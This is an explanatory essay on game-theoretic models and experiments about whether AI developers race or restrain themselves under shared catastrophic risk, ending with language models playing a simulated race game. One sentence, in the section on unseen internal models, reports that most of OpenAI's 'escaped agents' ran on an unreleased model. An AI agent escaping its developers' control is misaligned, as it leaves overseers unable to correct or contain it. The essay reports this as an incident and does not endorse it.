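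Replies to the post disputed the ratio of W to D. One reader pointed out that a person who expects the winner to shape the whole future might value winning as much as they dread doom, which brings the cutoff back to 50%. The same reader noted that fast progress could let a leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, so the leader might take a gamble that is bad for everyone else. The author thought that most government decision-makers do not take longer lives into account, but that heads of AI companies might. These objections concern particular people's payoffs, so they cannot be settled with a general model.

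The author also conceded that when the risk is very low, the two sides may prefer a joint race to a joint pause, if the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing. Game theorists call this deadlock, and it is close to Matthew Barnett's view of the industry. In the worked example, suppose joint restraint were worth only 0.5 because people would die of diseases that AI could have cured. At a 10% risk, each developer's payoff from a joint race would be 0.63, so both would prefer it to a joint pause, and a treaty would fail because neither wanted one.

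Harmony rarely occurs in the post's model because a second project adds no danger. A reader suggested a game in which any launch leads to ruin. The author replied that if a loser's misaligned system could also cause doom, the game would be harmony throughout the upper range of risk. Under that assumption, two racers are again more dangerous than one.

An earlier blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), defends the opposite view, that the AI race is a permanent prisoner's dilemma. It contrasts the race with overfishing, where defecting becomes less rewarding as the fishery is ruined and everyone can see the damage. An AI lead doesn't wear out, and rivals cannot easily see each other's safety failures. The author ranks racing alone above joint restraint as the best result for each player, but doesn't derive this ranking from a probability of disaster. The post concedes that the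 ranking depends on solving alignment, and that racing makes this less likely. If a racer will probably lose control of its AI, winning is worth much less and the game becomes more like a stag hunt.

The same post observes that the prize need not be real, as long as the decision-makers believe in it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the case for racing underestimates the risks and overestimates the private benefits. If this is right, some developers may act as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma when their true payoffs would let them stop.

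### When the rival is already racing

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled two countries at the policy institute RAND. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach artificial general intelligence gets A and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost for the danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a probability x of coming first, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

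(0.5 − x)(A − B)

is greater than the shared cost, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the dividing line is a cost of 2.4. Joint acceleration remains an equilibrium on both sides of that line. The whole cost falls due as soon as one country accelerates, so a country facing an accelerating rival loses nothing more by joining in.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one succeeds. If success in any one round is unlikely, and the countries do better in the meantime by developing carefully than by both accelerating, each can deter the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response. The threat is weaker when success is near, because few rounds remain in which to carry it out.

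David Tan reaches a darker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the paper in which a shared catastrophe fails to deter anyone. He models the moment of deployment. Let V be the value of an aligned system, a the probability that it is aligned, I the cost of the investment and D each side's loss from catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- Leader: aV − (1 − a)D − I
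- Follower: −(1 − a)D

The expected loss (1 − a)D is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading beats following whenever V is above I/a, but the leader expects a net gain only if V is above (I + (1 − a)D)/a. He calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect a net loss.

Suppose a is 0.7, I is 7 and D is 100. The thresholds for V are then 10 and about 53. If V is 30, the leader expects −16 and the follower −30, so each tries to be the leader. If D rises to 1,000, the lower threshold stays at 10 and the upper one rises to about 439. The suicide region grows because deployment is now bad for the players in more of the cases where they would have deployed anyway. A worse catastrophe does not make anyone keener to deploy, and a more likely one makes them slightly less keen because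 the leader is less likely to collect the prize. For example, if a fell to 0.35, the lower threshold would double to 20.

The weak point of the argument is that it compares only leading with following, and both assume that somebody deploys. In the stag hunt at 30% risk, that means comparing 0.49 with 0.28 and ignoring the comparison of 0.7 with 0.8. Tan acknowledges this, saying that RAND's model applies before the race begins, while his applies once the race is under way and the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". For a nuclear standoff, he assumes instead that waiting preserves the peace. The size of the catastrophe then no longer cancels out, and the larger it is, the larger the prize needed to justify an attack. The same would be true of an AI race if a developer could count on its rival to wait for as long as the developer itself waited.

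His result is therefore a good account of how the bad equilibrium in a stag hunt looks to the players, but it doesn't rule out another equilibrium. The result also depends on the leader and the follower facing the same probability of catastrophe. If a second racer made a safe outcome less likely, the losses would no longer cancel.

A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of alignment at 70% and its rival's at 60%, a catastrophe that would do 100 units of harm adds 10 units to the advantage of leading, and one that would do 1,000 adds 100. A more harmful potential catastrophe therefore speeds up the race, at least among players who trust themselves more than others.

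Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. Developers could post collateral that they would forfeit if they deployed without independent safety certification, or they could share the prize. If they split the prize equally, none of them has any reason to lead. Similarly, in the worked example, if e is zero, a developer whose rival is racing gains nothing by racing too, and holds back if a second racer adds any danger.

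### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two self-interested states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Winning the race without a catastrophe is worth 1 to a state, and losing without one is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how far the winner dominates the loser. A catastrophe does harm C. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. A state that pauses runs no such risk if it wins, but it is less likely to win.

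Their formulas give two cutoffs for C when the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9, pausing is best whatever the rival does, which Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony. Doubling their measure of uncertainty lowers the cutoffs to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less certain to win. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers them. By this account, a moratorium will hold without any trust if states think catastrophe is about nine times as bad as winning is good.

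That result depends on the model's definition of a pause, under which a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first. It has about an 18% chance of doing so against an equally capable racer, and its victory would be perfectly safe. Its pause therefore lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, which matters a great deal if C is large. Under an ordinary moratorium, a state that complied would build nothing and could not win. If the model sets its chance of winning to zero, racing becomes the better reply to a racer however large C is, and Safe Harmony disappears. The stag hunt remains, so the paper supports the claim that a moratorium can be stable more strongly than the claim that it can work without trust.

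Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. These show that concern has spread, but not that leaders now think a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the paper, accepts that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more benefit than cost in racing. A reader commented that China mainly wants to spread cheap models through its industry and is hardly in this race. If so, the United States may not have the racing rival it has been preparing for, and should ask whether racing alone is worth the risk.

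States of unequal ability face a different problem. Suppose C is 2 and the stronger state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. Equal states with the same C would be in a stag hunt. The stronger state does best by pausing even if the weaker one races, because it would still win 62% of the time, and safely. The weaker state does best by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. The stronger state is sincerely cautious, but the weaker state uses that caution to catch up.

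## How competition lowers safety when everyone knows the risk

Treating the decision as a choice between racing and holding back leaves out how careful a developer is while it races. Two models show how competition can gradually make developers less careful. In both, every developer knows exactly how dangerous its choices are and would suffer from a disaster along with everyone else, so ignorance cannot explain the danger that remains.

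### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

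As in the earlier worked example, a team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. μ is how much ability counts compared with corner-cutting. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If μ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point in a contest where capabilities differ by several points, so doing this will seldom change the result. If μ is 0.1, the result depends almost entirely on corner-cutting.

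Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then face the same decision and choose the same s. To find it, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- **Gain:** its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the gain is εes/μ.
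- **Cost:** with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The cost is ε/n.

As long as the gain exceeds the cost, every team keeps cutting. But as s falls, winning is worth less, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The cuts stop when the two sides balance:

es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.

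With two teams, and e and μ both equal to 1, each team's safety level s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams started at 0.8, a team that cut its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.008 and lose 0.005, so it would make the cut. At 0.5, the gain and the loss are both 0.005, so neither team benefits from cutting further. With five teams, each has only a one in five chance of winning, so it would lose only 0.002 from the same cut. The teams therefore keep cutting until s is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

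The teams gain nothing by taking this risk. Both teams in the first case make the same cuts, so each still wins half the time, as it would have with full precautions. But each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With five teams, it falls from 0.2 to 0.04. Every team could work this out in advance, and none could improve its result by being more careful alone.

An enmity of 1 is extreme, because a team with that much enmity considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. If e is 0.6, as in the earlier example, the risk is about 17% with two teams and 67% with five. If e is 0.5 or less, two teams take full precautions. Competition is therefore dangerous in this model only if en is greater than μ. People can reduce e and n, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between rivals, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

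### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

When μ is 2, with two teams and an enmity of 1, the formula gives s = 1 and no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if all capabilities are public.

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, which here is x/2. A weak team gives up little by cutting safety, because the extra danger matters only if it would have won anyway, which is unlikely. A strong team is more careful, but its safety level cannot exceed 1, the level it would have chosen without knowing its capability. In this case, knowing its own capability can only make a team less safe.

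When capabilities are public, the leader knows that the runner-up can overtake it by cutting safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety and Δ is its advantage in capability. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the runner-up's payoff from losing, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/e, at which point the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

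The following table applies these rules to three pairs of teams.

| Capabilities | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.2 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 0% | 75% | 70% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, a lopsided race is safe and a close race is very dangerous. If teams know only their own capabilities, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which can happen only if its rival is also weak. When μ is large, both teams are weak less often than they are closely matched.

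Whether teams are safer with public information or with knowledge of only their own capabilities can depend on enmity and μ. If both are 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% if teams know only their own capabilities. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when teams know no team's capabilities, not even their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

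In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck through a number m, the decisiveness of the race. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. With an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, they found that public information was riskier than private information only when m was above 6. Luck matters more when m is lower, so cutting corners on safety is less likely to change the winner, and close rivals have less reason to do it. In this version, teams that know nothing are still always at least as safe as teams that know their own capabilities.

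Emery-Xu and colleagues see both effects of information in the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. But the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik revealed a close rival, and the United States sped up its own program. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

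### Keeping pace with safety

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety once and cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Speeds range from 0 to 1, as before, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold rises at a rate g, also between 0 and 1. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which this happens, and it may grow as the leading firm's capability gets further above the threshold.

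A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The firm can pace, which means moving at speed g along the threshold, or race, which means moving at speed 1 and letting capability get ahead of safety.

If the two firms are level and choose a speed together, their profits grow at α − β when both race and at g(α − β) when both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth rate, so they are better off pacing if the hazard is greater than that.

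A firm that decides alone makes a different comparison. Suppose it is slightly ahead, exactly on the threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. In return, there is no danger until the rival catches up. The leader slows down if the hazard is greater than (1 − g)α.

These two cutoffs are the boundaries between the three levels of risk described earlier:

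- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not.
- **Between the cutoffs:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − g)α:** pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not.

If the hazard changes as the firms advance, the cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make a race worth the same to the firms. The middle region has a width of (1 − g)β because firms that choose together take into account β, the harm that one firm's progress does to the other, while a firm that chooses alone ignores it.

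In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the rate at which firms discount future profits is 3. The cutoffs are therefore 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A leader that is 0.1 ahead gets 0.3448 by racing, measured relative to its current profit. It gets 0.3396 if it slows down alone until its rival catches up and both then race, so it races. If the rival also slowed down after catching up, the same formulas would give the leader about 0.370. The table adds two other hazards for comparison.

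| What the leader does | Hazard 0.3 | Hazard 0.9 | Hazard 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 0.435 | 0.345 | 0.313 |
| Slows down, and the rival keeps racing | 0.389 | 0.340 | 0.322 |
| Slows down, and the rival then paces too | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| Equilibria | Racing only | Racing and pacing | Pacing only |

In the middle column, the leader loses only 1.5% if it slows down alone and gains 7% if its rival follows. It should therefore try slowing down if it sees even a 17% chance that the rival will follow. Racing remains an equilibrium because each firm is sure that the other will not follow.

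A lead can make restraint harder. If the hazard is a constant 0.6, two firms that are level each get 0.400 by pacing and 0.385 by racing, so they prefer to pace. A firm that is 0.1 ahead also gets 0.385 by racing, but only 0.370 by letting its rival catch up and then pacing, because it gives up its lead. So it keeps racing, even though pacing would be an equilibrium if the firms were level.

The time units in that example are arbitrary, so here is a made-up example with more familiar numbers. Suppose α is 0.5 a year, β is 0.4, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 0.2. The cutoffs are then 0.05 and 0.25, which correspond to a 5% and a 22% chance of disaster in a year. Two firms that cared only about profit could keep racing at a risk of 20% a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. The model also leaves out that the people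 who run AI companies presumably value their own lives.

The firms must also start pacing early enough. Systems above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. With the annual numbers and a hazard of 0.1, two firms that are level will pause if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If catching up takes longer, they would rather keep racing and collect profits while they can.

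### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Both cutoffs contain the factor 1 − g, so they shrink as safety research speeds up. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes the threshold, racing is no longer an equilibrium when safety research nearly keeps up with a full race.

The result is different if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Faster safety research keeps the racers closer to the threshold, which reduces both the danger of racing and the extra profit from it, so a firm whose rival is racing may still prefer to race. With α at 2, β at 1 and a discount rate of 3, racing remains an equilibrium at every safety speed g below 1 if the hazard rises by no more than 4 for each unit of distance. If it rises by 4.8, racing is an equilibrium when g is 0.5 but not when g is 0.9.

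Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, but does not guarantee it. If the race continues, the research also makes it less dangerous.

### Models that rivals cannot see

An AI company can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race unseen for time L and gain a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival will also race once it notices, but the first firm keeps its lead, so a longer lag increases the gain from cheating.

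When the hazard is constant and lies between the two cutoffs, joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With the annual numbers, the longest tolerable lag is about 20 months at a hazard of 0.1 and only 4 months at a hazard of 0.06. Above the upper cutoff, joint pacing can be an equilibrium with any lag, because a firm prefers to pace whatever its rival does. Below the lower cutoff, it is not an equilibrium even with a very short lag.

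Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag, which is roughly what Amodei and Altman promised to allow. Their model also assumes that a hidden system poses no danger until the firm deploys it. This is too optimistic, since most of OpenAI's escaped agents ran on an unreleased model. If hidden systems are dangerous before deployment, cheating is less attractive than in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but rivals may not learn of the danger in time.

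A firm may also keep racing because its rival could be slow to notice if it stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop but cannot resume. A firm that stops falls behind and remains exposed to disaster until its rival notices and stops too. If noticing takes too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years for this to happen, if we read the time units as years. The risk of disaster in that example is so high, at 63% a year, that stopping first is worthwhile even if the rival responds very late.

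### Two kinds of transparency

Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy does, but they study different kinds of information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are before making a single choice, so a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut corners on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn how fast their rivals are moving and can respond, so each can make its restraint depend on its rivals' restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected information to play a different role if countries could make agreements and respond to each other's behavior.

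An agreement would therefore benefit most from evidence that each company is keeping to the agreed speed. Evidence of exactly how close the companies are could do harm, at least if the agreement might fail. The two kinds of evidence are hard to separate in practice, because an evaluator who measures a company's progress over time also learns its current level.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can also do harm if the firms distrust each other deeply. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop, for example because it thinks the danger is imaginary. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. In their example, again with time in years, two willing firms can still stop on a prearranged date if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years,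 each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither does. If it takes less than about seven months, a firm is willing to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow. Faster news can prevent willing firms from stopping only if the chance of a willing rival is between about 7% and 12%. Between about 5% and 7%, firms stop only if news travels fast enough, and below about 5% nobody stops however fast it travels.

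In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers the most extreme form of openness, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so there is no prize for speed. Each laboratory's research also advances everyone's systems, so the laboratory bears all of the danger its research adds. In Gan's model, the laboratories slow down to the speed they would have chosen together. He concedes that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it helps foreign rivals. A company would also have to give up most of the commercial advantage it is racing for.

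### More firms, and more than one source of danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share on speed. Above a critical number, the firms race even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stayed out would still suffer any catastrophe the others caused, so it may as well try to win.

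The critical number also determines whether limiting firms' resources, such as computing power, improves safety. Extra resources always speed up development. When there are few firms, they can also make the result safer, because the firms spend part of them on safety. Above the critical number, they make the result more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make the result less safe in an industry with only a few firms, though it would still slow development.

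In Armstrong's model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness contributes, for example because both sides run dangerous tests. If both teams contribute equally, a winning team bears only half the effect of its own safety cuts, so each team cuts more. With two teams, e and μ equal to 1, and no role for luck, the risk under their formula rises from 50% to 75%. In the two-choice games, a second racer added to the danger from the first, which was a reason to hold back. Here the teams share responsibility for the outcome, so each has less reason to be careful.

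### Unequal rivals

The teams in Armstrong's model differ in capability but want the same things. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a leader and a laggard that must decide whether to use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If hostility between them is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard takes the risk only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report from an earlier version of this work that a wider capability gap makes a race safer when hostility is low and more dangerous when hostility is high. A laggard that dreads losing may be able to win only by taking risks.

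Rivals may also care about disaster to different degrees. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind it less than democracies, since democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy responds to a careless autocracy by cutting its own safety too. The evidence from war may not apply to a disaster that would kill the autocrat too, but the result holds for any pair of rivals in which one minds disaster less. A company could therefore lower its standards in response to a less careful rival without changing its opinion of the danger.

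All of these models also assume that developers can measure the danger. Real developers do not know s or where the safety threshold is. If they overestimate their safety, they will take more risk than they knowingly accept in order to compete. A real company could also raise its safety budget sharply, years after setting it, if its own systems began to behave alarmingly. Armstrong's model rules this out because developers choose their level of safety only once.

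### Rules about safety and rules about speed

None of the basic models includes a government, but later ones suggest what one could do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public AI project that put safety first could make private firms more cautious, and that a company that credibly commits to moving more carefully should lead its rivals to slow down. The response is weaker in Gan's model. When one laboratory adopts the speed that would be best for all, the others slow only part of the way to it, so a pledge by a single company achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

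Gan also estimates how much a common rule might reduce the risk. His model covers the period from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the speed that was best for the group, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%.

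Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose the strength of competition that would make the laboratories race at the assumed speed. The model therefore indicates how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that competition is that strong. The benefit of delay also depends on Gan's assumption that safety knowledge keeps accumulating while capability research slows. If safety knowledge stopped accumulating, a longer period with dangerous systems could increase the risk.

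On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that it could reduce the risk through better safety work but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain just as much by going faster. Even requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from the 5% he assumes, would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54% if laboratories could still use the rest to race.

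## Experiments in which groups face a shared disaster

The models so far describe players who calculate exactly and never act out of trust, spite or confusion. Real people may do better or worse. Experimenters have tested this by giving small groups money and telling them that they will probably lose it unless enough of them make sacrifices. Every player hears the rules and the odds beforehand.

### A target that everyone knows

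Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each player €40 (*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, 2008). In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the fund went toward a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the group.

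| Risk of loss if the group fails | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% are unsurprising, because players who cared only about money did better by letting the group fail. At 50%, they had nothing to gain from success. Only the 90% groups faced a disaster that was clearly worth preventing. Paying in full would have made their members five times better off than paying nothing, yet half of these groups failed. They fell only slightly short, so their members contributed most of the money needed to prevent the disaster and then usually lost what they had left.

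One likely reason is that the group has a target but no rule for who should pay. If five players have paid €20 each, the sixth does best to pay the last €20. But she would keep more money if the others covered her share, and she can try to make them do so by holding back early. If too many players hold back, the group can run out of time, because nobody can pay more than €4 a round.

Five groups failed, which supports the claim that knowing about a danger is not enough to prevent it, but the other five show that people can sometimes prevent it without a contract or a government to enforce one. With only ten groups, the true success rate at 90% risk could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

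In 2018, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% game with the same rules as a baseline, then gave the six players different starting sums, from €20 to €60. The poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than the richer ones. AI developers are unequal too, and in a joint slowdown they would similarly quarrel over who should give up the most.

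*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports an experiment in which groups did better when their members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. Cooperative players became more willing to keep paying after the group had fallen behind, but the messages had no such effect on free riders, who left the paying to others. Public statements by worried developers might likewise help those who already want to slow down stay committed, without changing the minds of those who don't.

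### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In the collective-risk game, every player knows that €120 is enough, but nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before people lose the ability to control it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this kind of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Some of their groups knew the threshold, meaning the amount they had to contribute to prevent a disaster, and others knew only a range. They also varied whether the players knew how large the loss would be. They concluded that fear of a known threshold makes collective action "virtually assured", even if the size of the loss is uncertain. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

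A made-up example shows why. Ten players have €20 each, and each will lose €15 if the group's payments fall short of a threshold, which they know is €100. If nine have paid €10 each, the tenth can prevent his €15 loss by paying €10, so he pays. He would still pay if the loss were equally likely to be €10 or €20, because it would still average €15.

Now suppose the loss is €15 again, but the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between €80 and €120. To be sure of reaching it, each player must pay €12, which is still better than losing €15. But if nine players have paid €12 each, the fund holds €108, and there is only a 30% chance that this is too little. By paying nothing, the tenth player saves €12 and takes on an expected loss of €4.50. Each euro paid in reduces any player's own expected loss by 38 cents at most, so paying nothing is the best choice for everyone, whatever the others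 do. All ten therefore pay nothing and lose €15 each.

In experiments, uncertainty about the threshold for disaster has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett and Dannenberg used this result to explain why countries can agree on a climate goal and then act as if they were unaware of the risk.

A little uncertainty does much less harm. In the example, a player can still have a reason to pay if the range is narrower than €15, because each euro paid within it then reduces his own expected loss by more than €1. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted such a dividing line between success and failure, and found that players' behavior was highly sensitive to uncertainty near it. Better science may therefore have no effect until it narrows the range past the line, and then have a large one. In the example,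 narrowing the range from €40 to €20 would not change what any player should do, but narrowing it from €20 to €10 could save the group.

According to the summary of the experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more when they know that a dangerous threshold lies somewhere ahead than when there is no threshold. They may still cooperate too little to avoid crossing it.

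The experiments with an uncertain threshold best support the argument about AI. The players know that the danger is real and that preventing it together would be worth the money, and they still fail. A developer deciding whether to train one more model is in much the same position as the tenth player. The next model probably won't cross the threshold, and the company gets the profit from it. If this comparison is right, tests that show which capabilities are dangerous would encourage restraint more than better estimates of how terrible a catastrophe would be.

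### A race between two people

Nobody in the games above gains by beating the other players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a prize for coming first. They recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies, and 340 players finished. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

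The winner, or both players in a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. Each player's probability of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. All players had to pass a test on the rules and could see their current risk on the screen.

The first three rows of this table show a player's expected points in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules. The last row shows what players actually chose after the first round.

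| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Share of choices that were Unsafe | 64% | 56% | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe would lose nearly nine tenths of the payoff that two careful players could expect. But a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a careful rival and adds only a 10% risk of a setback. The same temptation drives the teams in Armstrong's model, where a small cut in safety can decide who wins.

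Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' taste for gambling, which the researchers measured beforehand, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe more often at 10%, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers added the 10% games later, and 69% of the players in them were South African, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%.

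The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would do so were about 2.3 times as high, enough to raise a 45% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. The effect appears after rounds in which both players chose Safe, but it is statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers found these patterns only by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test them.

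The setback in this game hurts only a player who took risks and won or tied, while the loser gets a few points at no risk. An AI disaster would also hurt those who had been careful. So although the experiment is evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking when they know the odds, it can't show what they would do if a rival's carelessness could ruin them too.

### Language models in the same race

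In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play this game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but for different reasons. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did, but it did little to predict what this model did.

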